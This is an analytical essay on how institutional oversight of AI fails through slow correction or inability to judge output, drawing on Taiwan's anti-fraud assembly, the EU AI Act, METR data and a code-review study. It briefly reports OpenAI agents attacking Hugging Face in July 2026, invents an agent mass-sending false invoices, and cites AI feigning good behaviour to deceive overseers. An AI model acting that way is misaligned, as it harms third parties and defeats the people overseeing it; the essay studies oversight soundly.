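# Speed mismatch and loss of evaluability: two ways institutional oversight of AI can fail

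## What does it mean for institutions to oversee AI, and what are the two ways this can fail?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in line with human intentions or values. Much of the work on it is technical. Researchers train a model on behaviour that people approve of, test the result, and monitor the model once people use it. In institutional oversight, regulators, courts, auditors, company boards and public assemblies observe what AI systems do, judge it and correct it. For example, a ministry might fine a social media company for running fraudulent AI-generated advertisements, or a board might hold back a model after a bad test.

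How much depends on such oversight turns on what kind of thing one takes alignment to be.

### A property or a process

On one view, alignment is a property that a system has or lacks. Engineers would learn how to build systems that have it, check that a given system does, and release it with confidence. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, attributes this view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann takes this to mean that somebody could solve the problem once and for all. This may read too much into one sentence, since one can want a halt until certain problems are solved and still expect to keep watch afterwards. But the objections to the property view do not depend on who holds it.

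Großmann argues that people have to keep monitoring the effects of AI and reassessing its uses, because no one-time certificate can do that for them. One reason is that the human values an AI system is supposed to match differ between groups and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. Even if those values were fixed, there would be no general procedure for certifying that a complex system will match them under all conditions of use. Großmann cites proofs that such checking is computationally intractable or impossible in the worst case, but concedes that it can be feasible for narrow, well-specified tasks. Testing each AI agent separately is also not enough, since a group of agents can do harm together even if each one passed its own test.

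This conclusion is a form of process-based alignment, the view that people keep AI aligned through continuing deliberation, feedback and correction, and that alignment is not a fixed property of a system. ("Process supervision" in machine learning, which means rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning, is something else.)

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A bridge is sound or unsound on a given day, but inspectors still come back every year. Similarly, someone who holds the process view has to accept that an AI system behaves well or badly at a given moment, because otherwise overseers would have nothing to inspect. But on the process view, no certificate settles the matter in advance, so oversight depends on whether the people keeping watch can tell good behaviour from bad and act on it in time.

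Academic research increasingly treats alignment as a process, though not always one that involves public institutions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that has to manage the cognitive limits of both. A single coder classified the papers. The team excluded those mainly about AI governance before the full analysis, so the review hardly covers regulators and assemblies.

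Other papers use the word "institution" in different senses. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) borrows the idea of property rights from economics and applies it to modules inside an AI system, which compete for computing resources under rules that leave them worse off if they behave badly. *Institutional AI* (2026) covers whole networks of AI agents and humans, and proposes steering the agents through roles, incentives, observability and accountability, with norms set out in a "governance graph". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) addresses public oversight most directly. It argues that agreement on a fair procedure for setting an AI system's objectives would leave other sources of misalignment untouched, so society would still need ways to oversee and contest AI, and these would have to adapt as models and social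 conditions change.

### Civic AI

Civic AI is a version of process-based alignment with some government practice behind it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, and Caroline Green are developing it at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at the AI company DeepMind with replies to readers, Tang describes long-term alignment as "not a static property but a dynamic capability".

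The framework has six practices, most of them taken from the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. Attentiveness means noticing what the people closest to a harm notice. Responsibility means that somebody makes a checkable commitment to act on it. Competence means that the remedy works, and that audits and tests confirm it. Responsiveness means that the people the remedy affects can appeal and get it changed. These four practices form a loop, because responsiveness leads back to attentiveness. The other two concern the conditions in which the loop runs. Solidarity means shared infrastructure that makes cooperation easy. Symbiosis means AI systems that stay small and local by design, with caps on their resources and expiry dates on their mandates.

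*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, says that existing technical methods "remain indispensable" and presents its process-based approach as a complement to them. One reader of Tang's talk objected that the framework seems to assume AI is already mostly aligned. In reply, Tang distinguished making a single AI system loyal to the person it serves from preventing a society of loyal systems from sliding into conflict, which is the problem Civic AI addresses. Other readers doubted that small, bounded systems could survive competition from unbounded ones. Tang's hope that they can depends partly on AI developing gradually.

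In the talk, Tang claims that governance of this kind makes the failures of AI "legible, contestable, and reversible". Contesting and reversing a failure take time and authority. Legibility also requires someone who can look at what an AI system did and see that it went wrong.

### Taiwan's assembly of March 2024

Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to a wave of fraudulent advertisements in which AI-generated likenesses of famous people, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, recommended investments. In Tang's account, the government sent 200,000 text messages and brought 447 citizens together at 44 virtual tables of about ten. Language models summarised the proposals as people talked. The proposals included digital signatures for advertisements, joint liability of platforms for a victim's full loss, and slower connections for platforms that refused to comply. More than 85%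 supported the final package, and the law passed within months.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the event took place on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. The 200,000 messages produced 1,760 valid responses, fewer than one in a hundred, from which the organisers drew a sample matching the population by gender, age and residence. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people in digital occupations. Participants received a briefing booklet and two short videos and talked in their groups, and each group asked a panel of experts two questions. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of such exercises, adds that 436 people stayed to the end and completed the questionnaires both before and after.

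The citizens discussed a broader subject than scam advertisements, namely how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", and they voted on each measure separately. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for this, 86.2% said the same of the government (one could agree with both), and 85.5% wanted heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI. Most of these figures were slightly lower than before the discussion. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points to 55.6%. The three proposals that Tang names are not among the survey items with published results, though the citizens may well have discussed them. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang describes the group as mirroring the population by education, among other things. That is hard to believe, because only 11.7% of participants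 had left education at high school, vocational school or earlier.

The law followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 | Seven experts advise on the assembly's design and reading materials |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 9 May 2024 | The Cabinet approves an anti-fraud package with duties and fines for platforms |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes the anti-fraud bill |
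| 31 July 2024 | The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act takes effect |
| September 2024 | The ministry issues detailed rules for advertising platforms |

The Cabinet date comes from Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), the vote from Taiwan Today's *EY welcomes LY’s passage of fraud-fighting regulations* (2024), and the last two entries from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the detailed rules let platforms verify who is behind an advertisement by digital signature, by other electronic means or in person. It is less certain how far the assembly caused any of this. The ministry says the citizens' opinions "correspond" to the Cabinet's draft, which is at least as consistent with the assembly lending public support to a bill already under way as with the assembly writing it.

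It largely worked. The ministry told the Taipei Times (2025) that advertisements impersonating celebrities had fallen from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 by June 2025, though Tang's claim that by 2025 the scam advertisements "were gone" is an overstatement. The count comes from the ministry's own AI scanning, so it leaves out any advertisement the scanner failed to detect. Some of the harm may also have moved abroad. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* relays a finding from Meta's internal documents that scam advertisements blocked in one country often turned up in another.

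The legislature amended the act in December 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025) reported. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still pressing platforms to improve their detection, because fraudsters now use AI to mass-produce material and switch accounts to avoid getting caught. A supporter of process-based alignment would want oversight to keep adapting like this.

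### Observe, judge, decide, correct

The Taiwanese case has the parts that any institutional oversight needs. Chai describes the technical correction of an AI model as a supervisor who observes outputs, judges them and adjusts the model. Public institutions need one more step, because the people who see that something is wrong seldom have the authority to change it. That gives four:

1. **Observe.** Someone notices what AI systems are producing or doing. In Taiwan the ministry scanned online content, and more than 500 impersonated people reported fakes through an app.
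2. **Judge.** Someone compares what they have seen with a standard and reaches a verdict, for instance that this advertisement is a fraud.
3. **Decide.** Someone with authority chooses a response. The assembly advised, the Cabinet drafted and the legislature voted.
4. **Correct.** Someone carries the response out. Platforms remove advertisements and verify advertisers, and the ministry fines those that do not.

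An institutional cycle is the time an institution needs to notice a change, deliberate and put a correction into force. Taiwan took 130 days from the assembly to the day the act took effect, or 176 days counting from the experts' meeting in February. The full cycle was longer, because officials must have noticed the problem before they convened the experts.

A much quicker loop runs inside the slow one. Once the law existed, officials could act on individual advertisements under a rule that gave platforms 24 hours to remove them. Even this loop had delays. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says that the Taipei city government sent Meta official notices on paper every day or two from May 2025, and that it twice reported the company that summer for leaving fraudulent advertisements up past the deadline.

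Judging whether the ads were genuine, by contrast, was easy. Jensen Huang or his company can confirm whether he recorded an investment tip in Mandarin. The law made judging easier still, because a platform can find out who paid for an ad, and that helps settle whether it is genuine even when viewers may be unable to tell from the video. Taiwan's success is therefore good evidence that a democratic institution can sometimes act fast enough, but we can't infer much from it about cases that are hard to judge.

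### Speed mismatch and loss of evaluability

The citizens at the assembly seem to have noticed the difference. The organisers condensed the groups' questions into ten concerns, including whether the government's technology could keep up with developments in AI and how the government judges whether AI-generated content is true. People often voice these separate worries together, as Tang does in one passage of the talk.

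Speed mismatch is the failure in which overseers could judge correctly, but not by the time somebody needs the judgement. All four steps of the loop work, but they finish too late, as they would have in Taiwan if the fraudsters had moved on to a quite different scheme by July 2024. Loss of evaluability is the failure in which overseers cannot judge reliably with the knowledge and tools they have, however long they take. Here the loop fails at the second step. The institution may still observe, decide and correct on schedule, but it acts on bad verdicts, so it can punish harmless conduct and approve harmful conduct.

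A simple device makes the definitions exact. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a curve for a parliament. Let $A(t)$ be the chance that an overseer's verdict is right after time $t$ spent on reaching it. Let $a$ be the accuracy that the case requires, and $D$ the deadline for the verdict. Oversight succeeds if $A(t)$ reaches $a$ by $D$. Then:

- in speed mismatch, $A(t)$ does reach $a$, but only after $D$;
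- in loss of evaluability, $A(t)$ stays below $a$ for every $t$.

The accuracy ceiling is the highest value that $A(t)$ reaches. It is the best reliability that a given group of overseers can achieve on a given kind of output with unlimited time but only their present knowledge and tools.

In an invented example, two agencies must each judge whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Both start at 50% accuracy and need to reach 90% within a week. The first agency, whose accuracy can't rise above 95%, reaches 73% after a week and passes 90% on about the twenty-second day. It has a speed mismatch, which a one-month deadline would fix. The second can't rise above 80%. It reaches 65% after a week, 79% after a month and 80% after a year, so no deadline would be long enough for it to reach 90%.

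The deadline $D$ needs care because judging shares the available time with the other steps. Suppose that a new kind of AI output starts to do serious harm 200 days after it appears, and that deciding and correcting take 130 days, as they did in Taiwan. That leaves 70 days for observing and judging. If the harm instead starts after 100 days, even an instant verdict comes too late. So a speed mismatch can occur even when the judges are quick, because the legislature may be slow.

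The required accuracy $a$ matters just as much. It is low for film recommendations and high for drug doses, and it rises with scale because, as Großmann points out, even a very small failure rate adds up to many failures when people use a system millions of times. If the requirement in the invented example rises from 90% to 97%, the agency with the 95% ceiling can no longer meet it, and the speed mismatch becomes a loss of evaluability even though neither the agency nor the AI system has changed.

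The device also doesn't work for some questions, because it assumes that a verdict can be right or wrong, which requires a standard people have already agreed on. A given advertisement is either fraudulent or not, but whether platforms or the government should be mainly responsible for stopping it depends on what people want. Disagreement about that among 447 citizens does not mean they have lost the ability to evaluate anything. Großmann's point that human values are contested and keep shifting is another difficulty for the process view, in addition to the two failures.

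The ceiling depends on the overseers, their tools and the kind of output, and it moves when any of these changes. Someone who studies a well-made fake of Huang for a week may be no surer about it than after a minute. A verified record of who paid for the advertisement raises the ceiling for that person. The companies that met Taiwanese officials on 17 April 2024 offered other such tools, including SynthID, a technique for detecting AI-generated content. Some limits are harder to change. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive AI systems, no procedure can always determine while the system runs whether an action will cause harm. But such proofs concern the worst case, and they do not determine how often a particular regulator will be right about a particular kind of output. The ceiling can also fall. If fraudsters start opening new accounts every day, officials who rely on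 a list of known fraudulent accounts will be wrong more often, however long they look.

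## How can AI outrun the institutions that oversee it?

Speed mismatch takes at least three forms. Rules can lag behind capabilities, so that a law written for one generation of AI systems takes effect when people are using a much later one. A single action can be over before anyone can stop it. And AI can produce work faster than people can review it, even when they could review any one piece well. The time that overseers lack ranges from seconds to years, and a remedy for one form may do nothing for another. Doubling the number of reviewers will clear a backlog sooner, but it won't help stop an action that takes five seconds.

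### Wiener, Collingridge and the pacing problem

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the idea that people can always correct a machine simply because they made it. He accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But the machine can finish its task long before then, and human criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". In one of his examples, a driver's car hits a wall before he can react. In another, the owner of an automated bottle factory doesn't learn that he should have stopped production six months earlier until the unsaleable stock has bankrupted him.

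This is almost purely a speed mismatch, because Wiener's overseers do eventually reach the right verdict. But he added that understanding might take years or even generations. To anyone living through it, a delay that long would look much the same as never understanding.

Two later ideas explain why law in particular comes late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what effects it will have. Once they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues later described a "pacing problem", the growing gap between technologies that develop quickly and laws that adapt slowly.

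Marchant's gap and Collingridge's dilemma call for different responses, though they sound similar. Faster lawmaking would shrink the gap but would not resolve the dilemma, because a legislature that acts early lacks knowledge that comes only from experience with the technology.

### Rules that lag behind capabilities

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every $D$ months, and that an institutional cycle takes $T$ months. (Here $D$ is the doubling time and no longer a deadline.) While the institution completes one cycle, the measure grows by a factor of

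$$2^{T/D}.$$

With a doubling time of four months, a one-year cycle allows three doublings, or a factor of 8. Doubling the cycle to two years allows six doublings, which squares the factor to 64.

The formula also gives a deadline for new rules. If an institution's rules still work for systems up to $k$ times as capable as those its members had in mind, it has at most $D \log_2 k$ months to put them into force. Rules that still work after a fourfold increase in capability must take effect within eight months.

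The doubling time depends on what one measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. Its researchers give a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

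In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew about sixtyfold in those 29 months. It doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

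Later estimates are somewhat slower. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Four months is a reasonable working figure, but it is hard to say whether the trend has held since, because METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and the strongest model on its chart had reached that limit by May 2026.

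The formula can be applied to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply two years later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and toys, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. With a doubling time of four months, the 40 months from entry into force to December 2027 allow ten doublings, a factor of 1,024.

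| Interval | Months | Growth at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: from the citizens' assembly to the anti-fraud act taking effect | 4.3 | 2 times |
| AI Act: from entry into force to the first bans | 6 | 3 times |
| Digital Omnibus: from proposal to entry into force | 8 | 4 times |
| AI Act: from entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | 12 | 8 times |
| AI Act: from entry into force to high-risk duties, as first planned | 24 | 64 times |
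| AI Act: from entry into force to high-risk duties, as postponed | 40 | 1,024 times |
| AI Act: from entry into force to duties for AI in products, as postponed | 48 | 4,096 times |

A 1,024-fold increase would take models from ten-minute tasks in August 2024 to tasks of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, in December 2027. The postponement alone accounts for a factor of 16.

The intervals in the table don't all measure the same thing. Taiwan's starts when citizens were still debating what the law should contain, while the AI Act's starts after legislators had finished. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the time the act took to pass at over three years, so the full cycle for the high-risk duties is more than six. But Taiwan's law deals with one kind of fraud, and the AI Act covers everything from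 border control to toys, so a narrower European law would probably have been quicker too.

The exact factor deserves little weight because it depends exponentially on the doubling time, so small differences in that estimate change the result enormously. Over the same 40 months, METR's doubling time of 89 days gives a factor of about 13,000, while its longer-run figure of 196 days gives about 74. Even a factor of 74 is a large change for a law to cover.

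The time horizon also may not track anything that a regulator cares about. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, mostly concern software, and leave out things like the realism of a faked video or the number of people who use a system. A thousandfold longer horizon doesn't mean a thousand times the harm. Other measures have their own doubling times, and some have none, since a test score above 50% can't double. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that more computing power and better algorithms together yield a gain of 12 to 15 times a year, or a doubling time of a little over three months. The centre calls this a gain in capability, but it measures what goes into AI systems.

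How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on how it is written. A duty to verify who paid for an advertisement works equally well however advanced the model that made the advertisement. A list of forbidden techniques, or a threshold set to cover the most powerful models of a given year, will go out of date much faster. So the formula gives the growth in what regulators are trying to govern, but someone still has to work out how much growth a particular rule can withstand.

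### Why the European dates slipped

Legislators had made their decision by 2024, but the law then stalled at the last of the four steps, carrying out the correction. The European Union attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies need the standards to know in detail how to comply. IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered it practically impossible to meet the original date, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

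The AI Act's delay may come partly from how much the act requires, as well as from slow institutions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that with the omnibus "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". If that's right, the same officials could have put a simpler law into effect sooner.

The new dates are supposed to be final. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing from 20 November 2026, lists them unchanged and advises companies not to count on a further extension, because legislators fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. It also notes that much of the act already applies. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025,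 and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Even the fixed dates leave some systems out. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties as long as its developer doesn't significantly change the design. Products that change often will lose this exemption sooner, which reduces the problem somewhat because their old assessments are the most likely to be out of date.

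### Actions that finish before anyone can intervene

Legislatures measure their delays in months, but a delay of minutes may matter for a single action by an AI system. Suppose the action takes time $L$ from start to finish, and people need time $R$ to notice it, judge it, decide what to do and stop it. They can stop it before it finishes only if $R$ is shorter than $L$.

In an invented example, an AI agent with access to a company's mail server starts sending a false invoice to 6,000 customers at 20 a second, which will take five minutes. An alarm reaches the employee on duty after one minute, and she needs ten more to read it, see that the invoice is wrong and shut the agent down. Her judgment is correct, but the last invoice went out six minutes earlier. A second employee would not help, because neither of them could read the alarm any faster.

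The same thing happened more slowly in a real case. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over three days in July 2026, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only a week after it ended.

Some people hope to solve this with an off switch. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei raises the idea for fully autonomous weapons. He suggests that a court or a legal review panel might hold the switch, or that developers might train the systems themselves to respond to legitimate authority.

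Wiener had already argued that being able to change a machine's course isn't enough to avert a disaster, because people may lack the information they need to know when to act. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients' muscles work but they fall over because they get no feedback about where their body is. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A panel of judges with an off switch can turn a machine off at once, but it first has to observe the machine and judge whether to do so, and a legal panel is not an obvious choice for doing that in seconds.

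Institutions usually deal with fast actions by making the judgement earlier, so that people can make it at human speed. An aviation inspector, for example, certifies an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so the process can safely take years. For AI, this means testing a model before release, limiting in advance what an agent may do without permission, or setting automatic limits, such as making a mail server stop after 50 messages and wait for a person.

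People who set rules in advance have to judge a whole class of future actions without having seen any of them. Someone who writes a rule for a mail server has to guess what could go wrong, whereas an employee who reads a false invoice knows what is wrong with it. A limit of 50 messages won't prevent the damage if 50 messages are enough to cause it.

### Output that arrives faster than people can review it

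The third way to fall behind needs neither a slow law nor a quick disaster. Each piece of output may be easy to check, and there is simply too much of it. If work arrives at a rate $\lambda$ and reviewers can check it at a lower rate $\mu$, then after a time $t$ the review backlog, meaning output that AI has produced and nobody has checked, is

$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t.$$

Suppose a licensing office can check 100 applications a day, and applicants start using AI to write them, so that 130 arrive each day. After 60 working days the backlog is $30 \times 60 = 1{,}800$ applications, and the newest one will wait 18 working days for review. The officials still judge applications as well as before. Unlike the employee with the mail server, they can solve the problem by hiring, because three more officials for every ten would let the office review applications as fast as they arrive.

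*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines a similar case at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the main code. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools, so the researchers regard it as close to a best case for the technology.

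The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because the early users were already far more productive than their colleagues. Developers started using AI at different times, which helps separate the effect of the tools from other changes at the company.

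Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the firm reached its target in the tenth month. AI's share of this increase is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Some of their other methods gave much smaller effects for adopting the tools, including one effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools were also not randomly assigned.

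The cause of the increase mattered little to the reviewers, though. The firm as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. If 100 pull requests a day had arrived before and reviewers could just keep up, 310 would now arrive and the larger pool could check 150 at the old pace. By the formula, the backlog would grow by 160 a day, to 3,200 after 20 working days.

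No such pile appeared. Developers still got 85% of their pull requests merged, compared with 91% before. What gave way was the review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers silently approved about half of all pull requests, meaning they clicked "approve" and wrote nothing, and this share hardly changed. Because there were so many more pull requests, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals each month but still commented on only about three pull requests.

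The waiting times fit this picture. He and colleagues measured the time from the first piece of work on a pull request to its merge. Among merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The overall figure fell because more of the firm's code bypassed the review queue, not because review got faster.

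The code showed no obvious signs of getting worse. The merge rate and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, both stayed nearly level. Developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix after an AI-written change than after other changes, once the researchers adjusted for the developers who made AI-written changes being busier in general. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if a third of the code had gone in without human review and much of it had been broken, someone would have had to undo it.

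The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the check before merging has become laxer. Reverts are more informative, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. A flaw that makes a program harder to maintain, or opens a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, can remain for years without causing a revert. The company also decided for itself which pull requests to label as AI-written, and may have used AI for the safer changes.

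The flat rates could mean that much of the old human review was unnecessary and that automated tools have taken over the useful part. They could also mean that faults are building up where nobody looks. The study covers ten months after the announcement at one company, and the researchers had no records of defects or outages, which would help most in deciding between these explanations.

The study also didn't test how often the reviewers' verdicts were correct. It is good evidence that people ran out of time to review, but little evidence on whether they could still judge what they read.

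An institution with too much to review therefore has a choice that the formula leaves out. It can let the backlog grow, or it can let work through with less checking or none. The second option is more comfortable, since nobody has to wait, and much harder to see from outside. A regulator who looked only at this firm's count of merged pull requests would have seen a company doing twice as much work with almost no queue.

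Letting work through unreviewed is more defensible when reviewers check a random sample, and this is often good enough. If 31 of 310 changes are faulty and reviewers check 100 at random, they should find about ten faulty ones, enough to show that something is wrong. But if a single change among the 310 would be disastrous, there is a 68% chance that they won't check it.

Scientific publishing may be next. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) says that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. The paper argues for reform and gives no measurements. It also says that reviewers used to treat clear and thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but that AI now makes all submissions read well, so reviewers must examine the substance of papers they could once have rejected at a glance. If so, AI lowers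 $\mu$ while raising $\lambda$.

Amodei expects a similar flood at the agencies that approve medicines. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system with many more candidates. Here he worries about patients waiting for good drugs, so he wants the agencies to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments.

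### Can institutions be made faster?

Amodei treats slow institutions as the central problem of AI policy. The US Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He accepts that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, since they hold serious powers and should not use them hastily.

Amodei's account of the recent past is a case of Collingridge's dilemma, which he mentions by name. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own, but it could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. Amodei says Anthropic had this trouble even with its own voluntary safety policy, since nearly all the effort spent on a fixed list of requirements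 can go to items that turn out to matter little. So the company supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the information would help legislators write better rules later.

By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was the cybersecurity abilities of his company's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He proposes to regulate AI roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.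 He calls the private arrangement "regulatory markets".

Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would govern, and his forecasts about AI are partly forecasts about his own products. But his argument has a difficulty whatever his motives. He worries that current policy efforts are at least a year behind the technology, which means a factor of at least 8 if the doubling time is four months. Yet he also wants policies for "the dangers that are emerging today" and warns against getting ahead of the evidence. At that rate, a law designed for today's dangers that takes two years to apply will apply to systems that have grown 64-fold on the chosen measure.

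He would presumably answer that a permanent testing body can update its tests without waiting for Congress. That works for new versions of the four dangers he names. But he wants the law to limit the power to block a model to those four, to guard against political abuse, so adding a fifth would mean waiting for Congress again.

Other writers put more faith in reform. *The 30-Day problem*, a short article by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, starts with a Pentagon directive of January 2026 telling the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow thinks "speed or democracy" is a false choice. She suggests that elected representatives could set broad limits and let standing bodies of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. They could also try out temporary rules in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products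 under supervision, or specify the results an AI system must achieve and leave developers to work out how. The Centre for Future Generations likewise wants procedures that let governments adapt rules as capabilities change, and more technical experts inside government.

Some of this exists already, as in Taiwan's 24-hour rule for removing advertisements. The European Commission can change parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it issues under powers granted by the legislators. According to the European Union's omnibus regulation, such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. At a four-month doubling time, the wait for objections allows growth by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8. The Commission also needs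 time to draft the rules, but this factor is still far below 64. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, which keeps some democratic control.

Even ordinary legislation can move faster than its critics expect. The omnibus amending the AI Act went from proposal to law in about eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. This is limited evidence of speed, because the omnibus mainly postponed duties, which requires no new standards or inspectors. But legislators also used it to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, partly because such systems had come into wide use since the original act passed. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

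How quickly an institution acts depends on the total time its steps take. Even if the European Parliament had passed the AI Act in an afternoon, the high-risk duties would still have started 40 months after the Act entered into force, because that time went to preparing standards and authorities. The centre's call for more experts inside government looks more useful here than quicker votes.

If legislators specify results and leave the method to developers, they don't have to rewrite technical rules every year. But someone then has to measure whether a system achieves those results, so the reform is useful mainly where results are easy to measure. Enow adds that slow deliberation often reveals risks that a rushed decision would have missed. This is plausible, but her examples are brief and she offers no data on how often it happens.

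A further limit, which comes from Collingridge, is that institutions must wait to see what a technology does once others are using it. More staff or better procedures can shorten the time spent thinking and negotiating, but not this wait. Suppose that reforms cut a 40-month cycle to 20 months. At a four-month doubling time, the factor falls from 1,024 to 32. But if 12 of those 20 months are spent waiting for evidence, removing every other delay would still leave a factor of 8.

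## How can people become unable to judge AI output however long they take?

Speeding up an institution helps only if its people can recognise a bad result when they have time to examine it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) collects reasons why they sometimes can't. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects humanity to survive if this loop works for AI, so he looks for ways it could break. Two are already well known: an AI's abilities could jump so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed, or an AI could behave well in order to deceive its overseers. Most of the essay is about simpler failures that require neither, in which people don't see what is going wrong.

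### Missing background knowledge

One of Wentworth's examples is a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches his enemy heap dung on a cloth over a hole, run water through it, and mix what collects there with coal and sulphur. To the lord, this looks strange but no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. If he had two AI advisers, one might tell him that the powder will explode, and the other that the ceremony lets people see distant places, perhaps to find gaps in his defences. However long they argued, he couldn't tell which of them was wrong, because he knows too little to follow the argument.

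The lord could learn chemistry, which would raise his accuracy ceiling. Staring at the heap for another month would not.

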